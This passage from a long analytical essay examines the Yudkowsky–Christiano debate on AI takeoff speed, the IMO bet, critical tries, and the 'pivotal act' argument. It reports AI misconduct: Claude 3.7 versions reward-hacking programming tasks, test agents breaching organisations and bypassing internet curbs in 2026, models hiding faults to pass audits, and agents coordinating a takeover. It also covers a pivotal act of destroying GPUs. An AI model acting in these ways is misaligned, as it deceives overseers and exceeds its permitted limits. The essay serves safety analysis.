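Yudkowsky replied that if an area of research could get little attention for two years and then leap forward, as had happened with EfficientZero, the line of research that leads to AGI might do the same. He asked whether Christiano's whole view rested on AGI coming from the mainstream of the field, and Christiano agreed that something like this was a "load-bearing assumption". Christiano expected any work close to transformative AI to be far more crowded than language modelling was in 2021, which was itself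 far more crowded than learning Atari games quickly. His view would be seriously challenged if a big application came from a clever insight in an uncrowded area, for instance if EfficientZero turned out to be crucial for making robots work.

This exchange was more productive than the argument about chimpanzees because it turned a dispute about the nature of intelligence into one about where people put their money, which we can observe before any AI catastrophe.

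### Why they struggled to bet

Christiano offered to bet with Yudkowsky on almost any question about AI, science or technology. Cotra suggested choosing a set of performance measures and betting on how many would rise above their trend within two or three years. Yudkowsky agreed in principle but expected that they would fail to agree on terms. Like Christiano, he generally expects trends that researchers can measure to continue, partly because researchers aim at their own benchmarks.

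He imagined how the negotiation would go if the time AI takes to get from human level to far above it had been getting shorter. Yudkowsky would bet that the trend would continue and say that Christiano's theory predicts a constant time. Christiano would reply that he too was entitled to follow the trend. Both men thought their views matched the present world well, so each was disappointed when he asked the other for a bold prediction about it.

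Christiano thought it was unfair that Yudkowsky kept saying AlphaGo and GPT-3 had surprised people like Christiano, but would not say in advance what should surprise them next. Yudkowsky answered that he was mostly less certain about the near future. Coding assistants, for example, might stagnate for five years or take a massive leap in two, and he said neither should surprise him much.

A more uncertain forecaster can still lose to a more confident one. Christiano proposed collecting events that Yudkowsky thought 20% likely and he himself thought only 5% likely. If none of five such independent events happened, Christiano would have given that outcome a probability of 0.95⁵, or 77%, and Yudkowsky 0.8⁵, or 33%. Somebody who had trusted them equally should then favour Christiano by about 2.4 to 1. For this test they needed several questions on which their probabilities differed, and they eventually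 found one that they could settle within a few years.

### The olympiad wager

The question was whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest in which the best secondary-school mathematicians have nine hours over two days to solve six problems. Christiano at first put the chance of this happening by 2024 at about 1%. He raised his estimate after looking at old problems and medal thresholds, because some years' problems would suit a machine much better than others. He recorded the final numbers in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* in early 2022.

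| Event at any IMO from 2022 to 2025 | Christiano | Yudkowsky | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| An AI performs at gold-medal level | 8% | 16% | Yes, in 2025 |
| An AI solves the hardest problem (usually the sixth) | 4% | No figure | No |

Yudkowsky stressed in the comments that they had settled on the olympiad only after he had named several events he thought more likely if Christiano was right, including a doubling of the world economy within four years. Christiano gave a 25% chance to four consecutive years of economic growth above 10% before 2045. Like his earlier bet on growth, a bet on this could hardly pay Yudkowsky before 2045 unless the world was about to end.

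Yudkowsky and Christiano measured the stakes of their olympiad bet in bits, where one bit doubles the odds in one person's favour. Yudkowsky gave a 16% probability to an AI winning gold and Christiano gave 8%, so Yudkowsky would gain log₂(16/8), or one bit, if it happened. If no AI won gold, Christiano would gain log₂(92/84), or about an eighth of a bit.

In July 2025, Google and OpenAI both announced scores of 35 out of 42, the threshold for gold. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), both companies' systems solved the first five problems and failed the sixth. The IMO's president confirmed Google's score, while OpenAI had three former medallists grade its proofs. A comment under Christiano's post reports that a prediction market on the question then resolved to yes, with Christiano's confirmation.

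Yudkowsky therefore won his bit. Christiano had been more confident that an AI would not solve the hardest problem than that it would not win gold, and he was right about the hardest problem. He had also said that a gold would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%, because it would suggest that progress depended more on engineering effort and social facts than on models slowly getting larger. He said the increase would be smaller if an AI won in only some of the years and without solving the hardest problems, which is what happened.

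Christiano warned beforehand that the wager mostly tested his intuitions about theorem-proving, a field in which he had never worked. The field had little investment, little economic value and almost no trend to extrapolate, so a surprise there would be weak evidence about whether crowded and profitable fields progress smoothly. For a while he recommended that people give Yudkowsky twice the weight if Yudkowsky won, but he withdrew this after a reader objected that neither man had thought very hard about the question.

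Progress towards the gold medal was fairly gradual. Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, notes in *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* (2025) that Google's specialised system AlphaProof had solved four of the six IMO problems in 2024, and that general language models could already solve two of six in a similar American contest. In May 2025, another Google model solved a medium-hard problem from that contest. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) concludes that the gold-medal scores showed no clearly new ability.

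That sequence looks like Christiano's picture, in which a slightly worse system comes first. But progress can evidently be quite continuous and still arrive long before most people expect it. In July 2021 the median forecast for an AI gold was 2043, and a year later it was 2029. Noam Brown of OpenAI said the 2025 result surprised even many of the company's own researchers. The method also changed. AlphaProof wrote formal proofs for a computer to check, whereas the 2025 systems were language models that wrote proofs in ordinary prose.

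### The 2021 predictions in 2026

The wager tested forecasts about a small field. Some of their other 2021 statements were about money, which is closer to the assumption Christiano's argument depends on.

Yudkowsky asked Christiano what the world would look like shortly before the end. He described Google spending hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research, a huge expansion of chip manufacturing, trillions of dollars going into research, and revenues probably in the trillions too. Yudkowsky said the whole description sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model.

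The spending part of it has come close. SiliconANGLE (2026), in *Alphabet's stock sinks after it bumps up AI infrastructure spending yet again*, reported that Google's parent company planned to invest between $195 billion and $205 billion that year. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, from Tom's Hardware, reported that the four companies' total would rise to that figure from $410 billion in 2025. Most of this is for buildings and equipment that also serve customers, so it isn't what Christiano meant by spending on automated research. Revenue is much further away. Reuters (2026), in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, reported on one of the two or three largest AI developers. It would take more than fifteen companies with that much revenue to earn a trillion dollars a year.

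Still, the trend in investment favours Christiano. He predicted that investment would rise rapidly well before the end, while Yudkowsky doubted that AI could earn enough under existing rules to attract it. The rise from $410 billion to $725 billion is also steep, but less than the tenfold leap that would have moved Christiano towards Yudkowsky's view. But Yudkowsky had allowed for an exception if AI found a large market that regulators didn't control, and writing software is such a market.

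Christiano's guess about coding assistants was less accurate. He suggested that the value of Codex, OpenAI's programming model of 2021, might rise quickly to somewhere below $10 million a year and then double every year. Even if it had started at $10 million in 2021, five doublings would bring it to only $320 million in 2026. Half of one per cent of the reported revenue of Anthropic, which sells coding tools among other things, would exceed that. If a tenth of that revenue came from coding, the market would have doubled more than nine times since 2021, rather than five.

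So the level was almost certainly far too low, but this doesn't make the growth sudden, because revenue that doubles every six or seven months still follows an exponential curve. Yudkowsky had suggested that Christiano should win if income from Codex rose smoothly and that he himself should win if it was jumpier, but they never agreed on how to measure this. Yudkowsky deserves some credit for saying that if he had to bet on a big jump in income anywhere, he would choose a lightly regulated product like Codex.

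Christiano also expected Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, to lose the advantage that let it sell them at what he said was a tenfold markup. *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (Fortune, 2026) suggests that competitors have not taken much of its business. We can't work out the markup from revenue alone, and Christiano did say that Nvidia might benefit from a general AI boom. But Yudkowsky had cited Nvidia's position as a poor fit for Christiano's view, and its persistence is weak evidence that heavy investment doesn't always let rivals catch up.

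Nobody has yet observed the stage the two men disagree about most. Heavy spending makes AGI less likely to come from a neglected line of research, but Yudkowsky said in 2021 that a trillion dollars could go into AI research and the fatal system could still be a strange prototype outside the mainstream. Christiano's month-long explosion has not happened either, so we can't say whether it would come years before a faster one. Yudkowsky thought that in some scenarios, about six months before the end, people might be able to declare him right, though he wasn't quite sure what he would do with the time. Christiano said he cared a lot about those six months and expected the situation to be clearer by then with or without a bet. Yudkowsky was more pessimistic about whether other people would notice.

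## How many chances there are to learn from failure

Six months of warning would help only if people could use the time to find out what was going wrong and fix it. Engineers usually make a new technology safe by building versions that fail, working out why, and building better ones. AI developers can do the same as long as each failure leaves somebody able to try again. A critical try is a deployment that nobody could try again if it failed, because the AI would have killed or disempowered the people who might have corrected it.

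Two claims about critical tries are easy to confuse. The first is that some deployment will be a critical try if developers keep building more powerful AI. The second is that people will learn too little from earlier systems to get that deployment right. Even if a critical try is certain to come, people might have learned enough by then, and in that case the length of takeoff matters a great deal.

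### What makes a try critical

In his 4 May 2026 post *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky argued that artificial superintelligence (ASI, meaning AI far more capable than people) gives humanity only one chance. A reader asked whether every extinction risk would count as a one-chance problem, since nobody can undo extinction.

Another reader replied with the example of an asteroid heading for Earth. If people can send missions to push it aside, and the first fails, they may have time to send a second. The number of tries then depends on how fast they work before the asteroid arrives. But if they build a shield close to the Earth, which they can't test until the asteroid arrives, that is a critical try, because by the time they learn whether it works, it is too late to try again.

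Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that humanity has to align AI before less careful developers catch up and on the first critical try, and that either condition alone would be terrifying by historical standards. A slow takeoff may give people more time, but a failed deployment at the end of it would be just as final.

Carlsmith places the first critical try at the point where AI gains a decisive strategic advantage. Until then, people are safe because the AI could not take over if it tried, but afterwards their safety depends on it not choosing to. This point may not be sharp, since each system in a series may be somewhat more likely to succeed at a takeover than the last. People also may not know when they have reached the dangerous systems.

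A critical try need not be risky. Carlsmith points out that drinking from a new bottle of water is a critical try, because the water could contain a deadly poison, but it almost never does. People also sometimes get difficult things right the first time by practising where less is at stake, as they did with the moon landing. The worry about AI is that no safe practice will be similar enough to the real attempt.

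Some critics think "first try" is the wrong name. One argues that general AI systems already exist and are too weak to overpower humanity, so developers will have made many attempts at alignment before they build one that is strong enough. This critic would call deploying that system a last try. AI would have done much of the research behind it, so it would be unclear how much of the attempt was humanity's own.

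The number of earlier attempts means little unless we know how similar they were to the new one. One of Yudkowsky's commenters suggested that the less an attempt resembles all the previous ones put together, the more it counts as a first try. If ten identical capsules have carried astronauts safely to the space station and back, the eleventh flight is hardly a first try, even with new astronauts. A rocket sent into orbit when nothing had yet reached space would be close to a pure first try. An AI deployment could follow many others and still be a first try if it differs from them in ways that matter.

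### Four ways to hold a decisive advantage

Carlsmith distinguishes four situations in which AI could disempower everyone, each with its own critical try. His definitions suggest that extra time would help much more with some than with others, though he doesn't rank them by takeoff speed.

| Who could take over | What would have to happen | How much a slower takeoff helps |
|---|---|---|
| One AI agent | That agent tries | A lot, because the rest of the world has time to keep up |
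| A group of agents able to coordinate | They all try, and work together | Little, unless people use the time to limit coordination or reliance on AI |
| Many agents acting separately within a short period | They all seek power at about the same time | Little, because the trigger can be sudden |
| Many agents acting separately over a long period | Their attempts add up faster than people correct them | A lot, if people notice each attempt |

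Carlsmith thinks people should try to make sure no single agent can ever take over. The rest of the world, including other AI systems, would have to stay strong enough to stop any one agent. This is much harder if an agent can quickly copy and improve itself.

But people will probably rely on other AIs to protect them from one powerful AI. They may need a superintelligent defender against a superintelligent hacker, and an army run by AI against another such army. The more people rely on these systems, the more power the systems would have if they turned on people together. A slow takeoff doesn't remove this danger, and it gives people longer to hand over the economy and the armed forces to AIs. The extra time would help if people used it to build defences that don't depend on AI agents, or to stop agents from communicating in secret. Carlsmith expects it will be difficult to stop highly superintelligent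 agents from coordinating.

AIs could also disempower people without coordinating. Suppose one agent escapes from its developer and spreads through servers in one country, and another later does the same elsewhere, unaware of the first. If the second escape comes six months later, people may already have regained full control, but if it comes within days, they may be overwhelmed. A war, a natural disaster, or seeing another agent try could give many agents a reason to seek power in the same week, even in the middle of a takeoff lasting twenty years.

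### Learning something and learning enough

In June 2022 Yudkowsky published a long list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone, and wrote that most of the danger comes from having to succeed on the first critical try. Christiano replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that Yudkowsky was equivocating between this claim and the claim that people can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures beforehand. Christiano accepts that there is a critical try, but thinks people can learn a lot before it. For instance, researchers can already study small-scale examples of alignment failure, and they have standards, not yet met, for understanding the inside of a neural network.

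Christiano does see a problem with relying on trial and error. Failures normally force engineers to fix whatever caused them, but companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so they could leave it unsolved until it was too late. He thinks this makes the problem vastly harder for institutions but the science only somewhat harder. He also says that no current plan is particularly likely to work without a lot of iteration. His hopes therefore depend on people having the chance to experiment and using it well.

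Yudkowsky did say in his list that people can gather information from weaker systems, but he was very negative about how much this would help. One commenter who compared the texts in 2026 judged Christiano's paraphrase a mild exaggeration and scored it "25% strawman".

Another commenter defended Yudkowsky with an analogy. If someone asks whether we will sell enough paintings this month to pay the rent, explaining that selling paintings brings in money doesn't answer the question. Similarly, everyone agrees that experiments teach something about alignment, and the question is whether they teach enough. But a third commenter complained that Yudkowsky's post gives no way to estimate how much is enough for AI.

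Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about how well lessons from weaker AI systems will transfer to systems that could take over. Yudkowsky thinks they will transfer poorly. Christiano expects them to transfer much better, partly because he thinks training will continue as AI gradually becomes more intelligent. In that case, developers would not have to align a weak system and then hope that its good behaviour survived one enormous leap in ability.

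### Two space probes and a line of forts

Yudkowsky's post argues from historical cases that people can learn a great deal and still fail. The Viking 1 lander had been working on Mars for six years when its engineers sent it a software update in November 1982. Nobody could go to Mars to repair it, so its designers had built it to accept updates by radio. The November update was meant to help with an ageing battery, but it overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive updates, including one to correct the mistake.

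The case matters for AI because developers rely on monitoring and retraining to correct their systems. If an error damages their ability to do either, or an AI interferes with it, they may be unable to correct anything else. One reader replied that more careful checking on Earth could have prevented the Viking error, which is probably true, but the engineers had the chance to check and still missed it.

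The loss of the Mars Observer shows that experience and testing can miss a critical fault. NASA lost contact with the probe three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Fuel and oxidiser vapours probably leaked past a valve, built up in the feed lines over eleven months, and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had flown other probes, understood the physics and could test equipment in a vacuum chamber, but no test on Earth reproduced eleven months of leakage in zero gravity. Yudkowsky thinks the step from today's AI to superintelligence is far larger than the step from a test chamber to space, and that developers understand it far less well.

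His third case is the Maginot Line, which France began to build in 1929 using the lessons of the First World War. The French left a gap at the Ardennes forest because they expected the Germans to take at least three days, and probably a week, to get through. That would have given the French time to bring up troops. In 1940 the Germans came through faster, and France fell.

The invasion of France was continuous in that one battalion followed another, but France could not study the first battalion and rebuild its forts before the next arrived. Similarly, gradual AI progress helps only if people can respond before the danger outgrows their response. One reader described this as a control theory problem, in which a system goes off course faster than its controller can correct it.

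Yudkowsky picked cases that ended in failure. Another reader pointed out that the German attack also had only one chance, and it succeeded. Having one chance makes a mistake more serious, but not necessarily more likely. An AI attempting a takeover might also have only one chance, if people shut it down after it failed. But the same reader doubted that a failed takeover would lead to lasting protection against the next one.

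### What weaker systems can reveal

AI is also harder to test than a space probe, because an AI might know that engineers are testing it. Yudkowsky compares the problem to deciding whom to trust with a billion dollars. Lending someone ten dollars first is a poor test, since a thief can see that ten dollars isn't worth stealing. A misaligned AI might likewise behave well until it could win.

One commenter asked readers to imagine spacecraft software with a variable called "is_test", which engineers set to 1 in every test and to 0 only when astronauts are aboard. Many other parts of the software depend on this variable, and nobody can read the code. Engineers could then learn little about the real flight from successful tests.

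A failed test tells the developers more, because it shows that something is wrong, but they still have to be able to fix it. In late 2021 Shah and Yudkowsky discussed whether AI could help researchers translate the activity of neural networks into human concepts. Yudkowsky said that if this worked, people would have better evidence that their systems were planning to kill them, but no way to make the systems stop planning it. He said he could keep inventing ideas for looking inside networks, and that about three would work if researchers tested 60 of them at the usual success rate of 5%, but he still expected the world to end.

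Shah answered that some methods also change the system. In adversarial training, for instance, developers look for inputs that make the system misbehave and train it to respond differently. Yudkowsky regarded such tricks as part of the plan all along and did not expect them to be enough.

Shah also thought that partial measures could raise the level of intelligence at which a misaligned AI becomes able to cause extinction. For example, if an AI only proposed plans and people carried them out, a fatal plan would have to be complicated enough that they didn't see where it led. Such measures would delay the first critical try and give people more chances to learn before it. Yudkowsky objected that a plan powerful enough to save the world would be dangerous even if humans carried it out, because they could not fully understand it.

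The order in which faults appear also matters. In his 2022 list, Yudkowsky considers an AI that behaves well in order to deceive its developers. If nothing else is known, we might guess that this deception is about the middle problem to appear, so around half of the problems of superintelligence would appear only after it. Researchers could try to produce the later problems early, in a laboratory, but they would have to predict them correctly, and their solutions would have to work outside the laboratory.

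Christiano replied that researchers can study deception in advance too. If they fail to solve it, people die whether or not it was hiding other problems. If they solve it, they can go on to study the problems it was hiding. This is a good answer to the claim that deception makes all further learning impossible, but it doesn't show how much time would be left for the other half of the problems.

Even a visible failure may leave people disagreeing about what it means. Responding to a suggestion that experience would show which alignment problems were hard, Yudkowsky (2016) worried that it might not do so before the "mission-critical stage". If simple systems went wrong, optimists could say that better prediction would fix the fault, and even if they were right, the world might end before prediction improved enough to fix it.

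### An illustrative model

A simple model shows how time and transfer combine. Let *n* be the number of correction cycles people can complete, which is the time available divided by the time per cycle. In each cycle, they notice a failure, find its cause, change the system and check the result. Let *f* be transfer, the fraction of what people learn on weaker systems that also holds for dangerous ones.

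Suppose that the risk of catastrophe would be 80% if people learned nothing, and that each cycle removes 30% of the risk that they can still reduce by studying weaker systems. These numbers are invented. The remaining risk is

*R* = 0.8 × [(1 − *f*) + *f* × 0.7ⁿ].

The term 1 − *f* is the share of the risk that work on weaker systems can't reduce, while the other term shrinks with every cycle.

| Correction cycles | Risk if *f* = 0.9 | Risk if *f* = 0.5 | Risk if *f* = 0.1 |
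|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 58% | 68% | 78% |
| 3 | 33% | 54% | 75% |
| 8 | 12% | 42% | 72% |
| No limit | 8% | 40% | 72% |

If a cycle takes six weeks, a six-week takeoff allows one cycle and a year-long takeoff allows eight. The longer takeoff reduces the risk from 58% to 12% if *f* is 0.9, but only from 78% to 72% if *f* is 0.1. Someone who expects very poor transfer could therefore agree with Christiano that takeoff will be slow and remain almost as pessimistic as before.

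The formula can also be written as *R* = 0.8 × [1 − *f* × (1 − 0.7ⁿ)]. Time and transfer are multiplied together, so each reduces the risk more when the other is greater. Raising *f* from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the risk by 10 percentage points if there is one cycle, and by 30 if there are eight. Extra time can't bring the risk below 0.8 × (1 − *f*).

In the model, *n* and *f* are independent, but in reality a slower takeoff might improve transfer by letting people work with systems closer to the dangerous ones. The number of cycles also depends on how quickly people work. If AI speeds up safety research as much as it speeds up progress towards dangerous systems, a takeoff half as long could contain as many cycles.

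Sam Marks, who leads a research team at Anthropic, wrote in the discussion of Yudkowsky's post that the value of preparation depends on how much time people have with less capable AI, how well they use that time, and how similar that AI is to its successors. These factors correspond roughly to *n*, the 30% removed in each cycle, and *f*. Marks thinks preparation can change the chance of catastrophe substantially. Besides learning from weaker AIs' failures, it would include getting those AIs to do alignment research and making the world harder to attack. He thinks Yudkowsky rarely writes about the best reasons for expecting such work to help.

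### More than one critical try

The model assumes all the danger comes from a single deployment. One of Yudkowsky's commenters expects several critical tries, because each generation of AI will help build the next, and an aligned generation could still produce a misaligned successor. If two tries each have an independent one-in-three chance of failure, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − (2/3)², or about 56%.

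Another reader observed that if critical tries never stop, the risk of each must fall quickly enough for lasting survival to be possible. Suppose the first try has a one-in-two chance of failure, the second one in three, the third one in four, and so on. The chance of surviving the first nine is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × ... × 9/10 = 1/10, and it falls towards zero as the tries continue. But if the chances of failure are one in four, one in nine, one in sixteen, and so on, the chance of survival stays above one half however many tries there are. Marks expects the tries to end, either in catastrophe or when people hand over to AIs that can deal with the problem from then on.

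People can also make some tries less critical. The commenter who expected several critical tries suggested more realistic tests, so that deployment would be less of a first try, and layers of monitoring to stop a failure before it became a catastrophe. The commenter doubted that companies would take the time. In several wargames run by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, players acting as AIs told their companies' CEOs that they could not reliably align the next model without slowing down. The CEOs told them to carry on because rivals were close behind.

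Another reader put much of their remaining hope in tools for seeing inside AI systems, which might catch a failure while people could still correct it. Someone replied that the company would then keep developing its AI for fear of its competitors, and people would die later instead. Catching a failure gives people another chance only if they stop long enough to learn from it.

### Anthropic's bumpers

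Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, an essay of personal opinion, proposes a way to get as many safe corrections as possible from the first AI systems that match human experts. It says that nobody is likely to understand alignment well enough in time to predict whether a particular attempt will work. It therefore recommends that developers build many different ways of detecting misalignment, so that they can correct an attempt that fails.

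Developers would audit a model several times during training. They might examine its internal workings or try to provoke it into misbehaving. If they found signs of misalignment, they would look for the cause, return to an earlier stage of training, change something and try again. Once no warning signs remained, they would start using the model, but keep monitoring it and retrain it if new signs appeared.

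Anthropic had already done something like this on a small scale. Its researchers found that partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 cheated on programming tasks by exploiting flaws in how the tasks were scored. They changed the training, which reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

The proposal assumes that repeated corrections will remove the warning signs fairly soon, and that a model without warning signs will then very probably be aligned. The second assumption is harder to defend, because each time developers reject a model that fails their audits and train another, they select a little for models that pass, and a model may pass because it hides its faults well. The author thinks that developers with excellent versions of all the proposed checks might be able to repeat the process thousands of times without weakening the checks much. With only two or three checks and some bad luck,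 a few repetitions might be too many.

Selection of this kind changes the conclusion of the model above. Suppose that *f* starts at 0.9 but is multiplied by 0.95 every cycle, because the audits become a slightly worse guide to what the AI would do if it could take over. The risk falls to about 33% after six cycles, then rises to 54% after twenty. These figures are only illustrative, but developers who keep retraining until every test looks good could end up less safe than if they had stopped earlier. The author suggests adding new kinds of checks late in the process, which the earlier rounds would not have weakened.

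Anthropic's proposal also covers only roughly human-level systems. An AI much better than people at reasoning about safety might get round the checks in ways no human tester had thought of. The hope is that aligned human-level systems would by then have done much of the research needed for their successors. That requires enough time between the two levels of capability, and each correction may mean throwing away part of an expensive training run.

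### The incidents of 2026

Several incidents in 2026 give a rough idea of how long correction takes outside a model. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked an outside company over three days. The company disclosed the attack three days after it ended. Four days later, according to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reported that OpenAI had also paused part of its training for two weeks.

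Two months after OpenAI began to contain those agents, another of its agents got around a restriction on internet access during training. Press Trust of India (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* that the company stopped the affected run. Anthropic's failures took longer to become public. At the end of July, Anadolu Agency (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* on breaches during faulty tests that dated back to April.

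The later OpenAI incident may have had a different cause, so it doesn't prove that the first correction failed. But two months were evidently too short to completely stop the company's agents from acting outside their limits. Assuming, optimistically, that a full cycle takes two months, a three-month takeoff allows only one cycle, a one-year takeoff six, and a three-year takeoff eighteen. With *f* at 0.9, the original model gives risks of 58%, 16% and 8%, respectively. With *f* at 0.5, it gives 68%, 45% and 40%.

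These incidents are much weaker evidence about transfer, because people were able to stop the agents and study what they had done. Nobody knows whether the same corrections would work on agents that people could not stop.

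## Why a fast takeoff favours one decisive act

In a fast takeoff, developers would have little time to correct their AI before it became too powerful to stop, and governments would have little time to act. Advocates of a decisive act conclude that the first developer with a powerful enough aligned AI would have to use it straight away.

| No. | Step | Does it depend on takeoff speed? |
|---|---|---|
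| 1 | Soon after one developer can build an AI able to take over the world, rivals can too | Hardly. It depends on how quickly chips and methods spread |
| 2 | At least one rival will misuse such an AI or fail to align it | A little, because more time lets developers learn more |
| 3 | Weaker AI systems cannot remove this danger beforehand | Mostly, because in a slow takeoff people can use them for longer |
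| 4 | Ordinary defences take longer to build than the first developer's lead lasts | Mostly, because a slow takeoff lets people start building earlier |
| 5 | So the first developer with an aligned system must use it to end the danger at once | As much as steps 3 and 4 do |

### The premises

Yudkowsky guessed in 2022 that two years after the leading actor became able to destroy the world, five other actors would be able to as well. His reasoning does not depend on how long takeoff lasts. He argued that chips are everywhere and that researchers keep improving and publishing their algorithms, so if all the large developers agreed to hold back, smaller ones would still reach the same capability later with less computing power.

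With several rivals, at least one failure is likely even if each is fairly careful. If five rivals each had an independent 30% chance of misusing their AI or failing to align it, the chance of at least one failure would be 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. At 5% each, it would be 23%. Real rivals' outcomes would not be independent, since they might all copy a good method from the leader or all copy the same mistake.

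A fast takeoff gives people little time to use weaker systems, but Yudkowsky also argues against relying on them for a reason that doesn't depend on speed. Critch quotes this argument in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* and agrees with it. A weak decisive act would have to be something that an AI could do while still too weak to be dangerous, but that people couldn't already do without it. It would also have to stop every other AGI from destroying the world a year later. Yudkowsky says no such act exists, because stopping everyone else takes a great deal of power. In his example, an AI that posted scientifically literate arguments on Twitter might improve public debate, but Facebook's AI laboratory would still destroy the world six months later.

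A weak AI might not prevent catastrophe even if it had enormous economic effects. In his exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky imagined a fairly crude AI doubling the world economy in four years by persuading several rich countries to open their borders and allow more housing. He thought everyone would still die when somebody later built AGI. This is a fair point about any single use of a weak system, but it doesn't rule out that a hundred weak measures could together make a takeover much harder. People would need time to put those measures in place.

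*"Pivotal Act" Intentions* sets out a shorter version of the argument, which Critch had heard from dozens of people. This version goes directly from the danger of other projects to the conclusion that the first group with AGI should use it to destroy the other projects' hardware. Critch replies that the group doesn't have to use AGI this way. Before the group has AGI, it will probably develop other surprising abilities, which it can show to influential outsiders who doubted they were possible. Those outsiders can then help regulate the technology.

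Critch's reply defeats the shorter version of the argument, which omits outsiders. The longer version includes the claim that outsiders would be too slow, so to judge it we need to compare how long the different responses would take.

### The timing condition

Let *A* be the time the act takes, *L* the first developer's lead, and *G* the time that gradual hardening of the world's defences still needs. All three start on the day the developer has an aligned AI able to perform the act. The lead ends when a rival has an AI that could destroy the world. The act is both necessary and possible when

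*A* ≤ *L* < *G*.

Suppose the act takes 1 month, the developer's lead is 3 months, and hardening needs another 24 months. The developer could then finish the act with 2 months to spare, but would finish hardening 21 months after the lead ended. Changing any of these numbers can change the conclusion.

| *A* (months) | *L* (months) | *G* (months) | Result |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 1 | 3 | 24 | The act is necessary, and there is time for it |
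| 4 | 3 | 24 | Both the act and hardening come too late |
| 1 | 0.5 | 24 | Both come too late |
| 1 | 30 | 24 | Hardening finishes in time, so the act is unnecessary |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Hardening finishes in time, so the act is unnecessary |

If the act takes one month and hardening takes 24, any lead of at least one month but less than 24 leaves enough time for the act but not for hardening. Yudkowsky's best case in 2021 was that only a few actors would have AGI for three months to two years, which is almost entirely within that range. A lead of less than a month is too short even for the act, so someone who expects rivals to be only two weeks behind has no reason to plan it, however fast takeoff is.

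The length of takeoff affects *G*, although it does not appear in the condition. Suppose hardening takes 24 months and people begin when takeoff begins. If an AI able to perform the act arrives after two weeks, about 23.5 months of work remain. If it arrives after a year, 12 months remain, which is still much longer than a three-month lead. People can finish hardening before the lead runs out only if the AI arrives after more than 21 months. A fast takeoff favours the act because it leaves nearly all of this work undone.

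All of these numbers are invented, and real ones would be hard to estimate. AI could shorten hardening by repairing software, but legislators would still have to debate and vote. The length of the act may depend less on how clever the AI is than on how quickly it can get materials, build machines and move them around the world. The developer would also have to guess its lead from what it knew about its rivals' secret projects. If the lead were equally likely to be any length up to six months, a one-month act would have an 83% chance of finishing in time. If the act turned out to take three months, the chance would fall to 50%.

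### Holding back until the AI is strong enough

Christiano assumed that a developer whose AI could transform the world would do so for the profits. Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that developers with any sense would "refrain from merely massively transforming the world" until they were ready to do something that prevented the world from ending. But if they needed much longer than six months to get from being able to transform the world to being able to save it, or if other people had the same technology, he thought somebody else would build an AI that improved itself until it caused a catastrophe.

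This adds a waiting period to the timing condition. If we count the lead from the day the AI could transform the world, and the developer then needs *W* more months before the AI can perform the act, it finishes in time only if

*W* + *A* ≤ *L*.

If the act takes one month and the developer has a three-month lead, *W* can be at most two months. If *W* is six months, the developer needs a lead of at least seven months. A fast takeoff keeps *W* short, so the act is easier to complete as well as more necessary. In a slow takeoff, the leader might wait for years while its rivals caught up.

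Holding back would also give outsiders less reason to prepare, because they would never see what the AI can do. Hardening would then start later and *G* would stay long, a side effect that Yudkowsky didn't mention there. A developer that follows his advice therefore helps create the situation in which only a decisive act is quick enough. Critch's advice to demonstrate surprising abilities might shorten *G*, but it could also show rivals what is possible and so shorten *L*.

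### An AI too dangerous to use

The developer in the main example has two months to spare. In the earlier model of learning from failure, two months was the optimistic estimate for one correction cycle, so the developer could find and fix one fault before it had to act. With a lead of five weeks, it could not fix any.

Its tests would also differ from the real task. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that nobody gets a thousand failed tries at burning all the GPUs, because people would notice. He also expected that if an AI's abilities rose sharply, many of the conditions that alignment depended on would fail at about the same time. A fast takeoff could therefore give the developer several new problems at once and hardly any time to solve them.

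Yudkowsky openly acknowledges that the act would be dangerous. In 2021 he said that an AI able to transform the world quickly, or take it over, despite resistance from human bureaucracies could already improve itself explosively if its developers let it run for longer. The developers would be relying on having "politely asked it not to". In 2022 he compared such an AI to a nuclear core, which melts down unless its operators actively maintain the properties that keep it stable.

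A developer might still reasonably go ahead if doing nothing were even more dangerous. Let *d* be the risk of catastrophe if nobody performs an act, *r* the risk that the AI causes a catastrophe while performing it, and *s* the chance that the act goes safely but fails to end the danger. Assuming that an unsuccessful act leaves the danger as it was, acting lowers the total risk when

*r* + (1 − *r*) × *s* × *d* < *d*.

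If *d* is 80% and *s* is 20%, the act is worth attempting if *r* is below about 76%. If *d* is 30%, with the same *s*, *r* must be below about 26%. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that he would accept an AGI that carried out the act with less than an even chance of killing more than a billion people. That makes sense for someone who thinks nearly everyone will die otherwise, but someone who puts the risk without an act at 30% should refuse an AI with anywhere near an even chance of killing that many.

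The act may also be unlikely to end the danger. One reader of *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* asked what the developer was supposed to do after melting the GPUs, since every government would consider it an enemy and countries would rebuild their chip factories and resume the race with more hostility. The developer would therefore need an AI that could defeat every army in the world, and would then have to become the government or persuade existing governments to cooperate. The reader doubted that such an AI would be much easier to make safe than one that fully shared human values.

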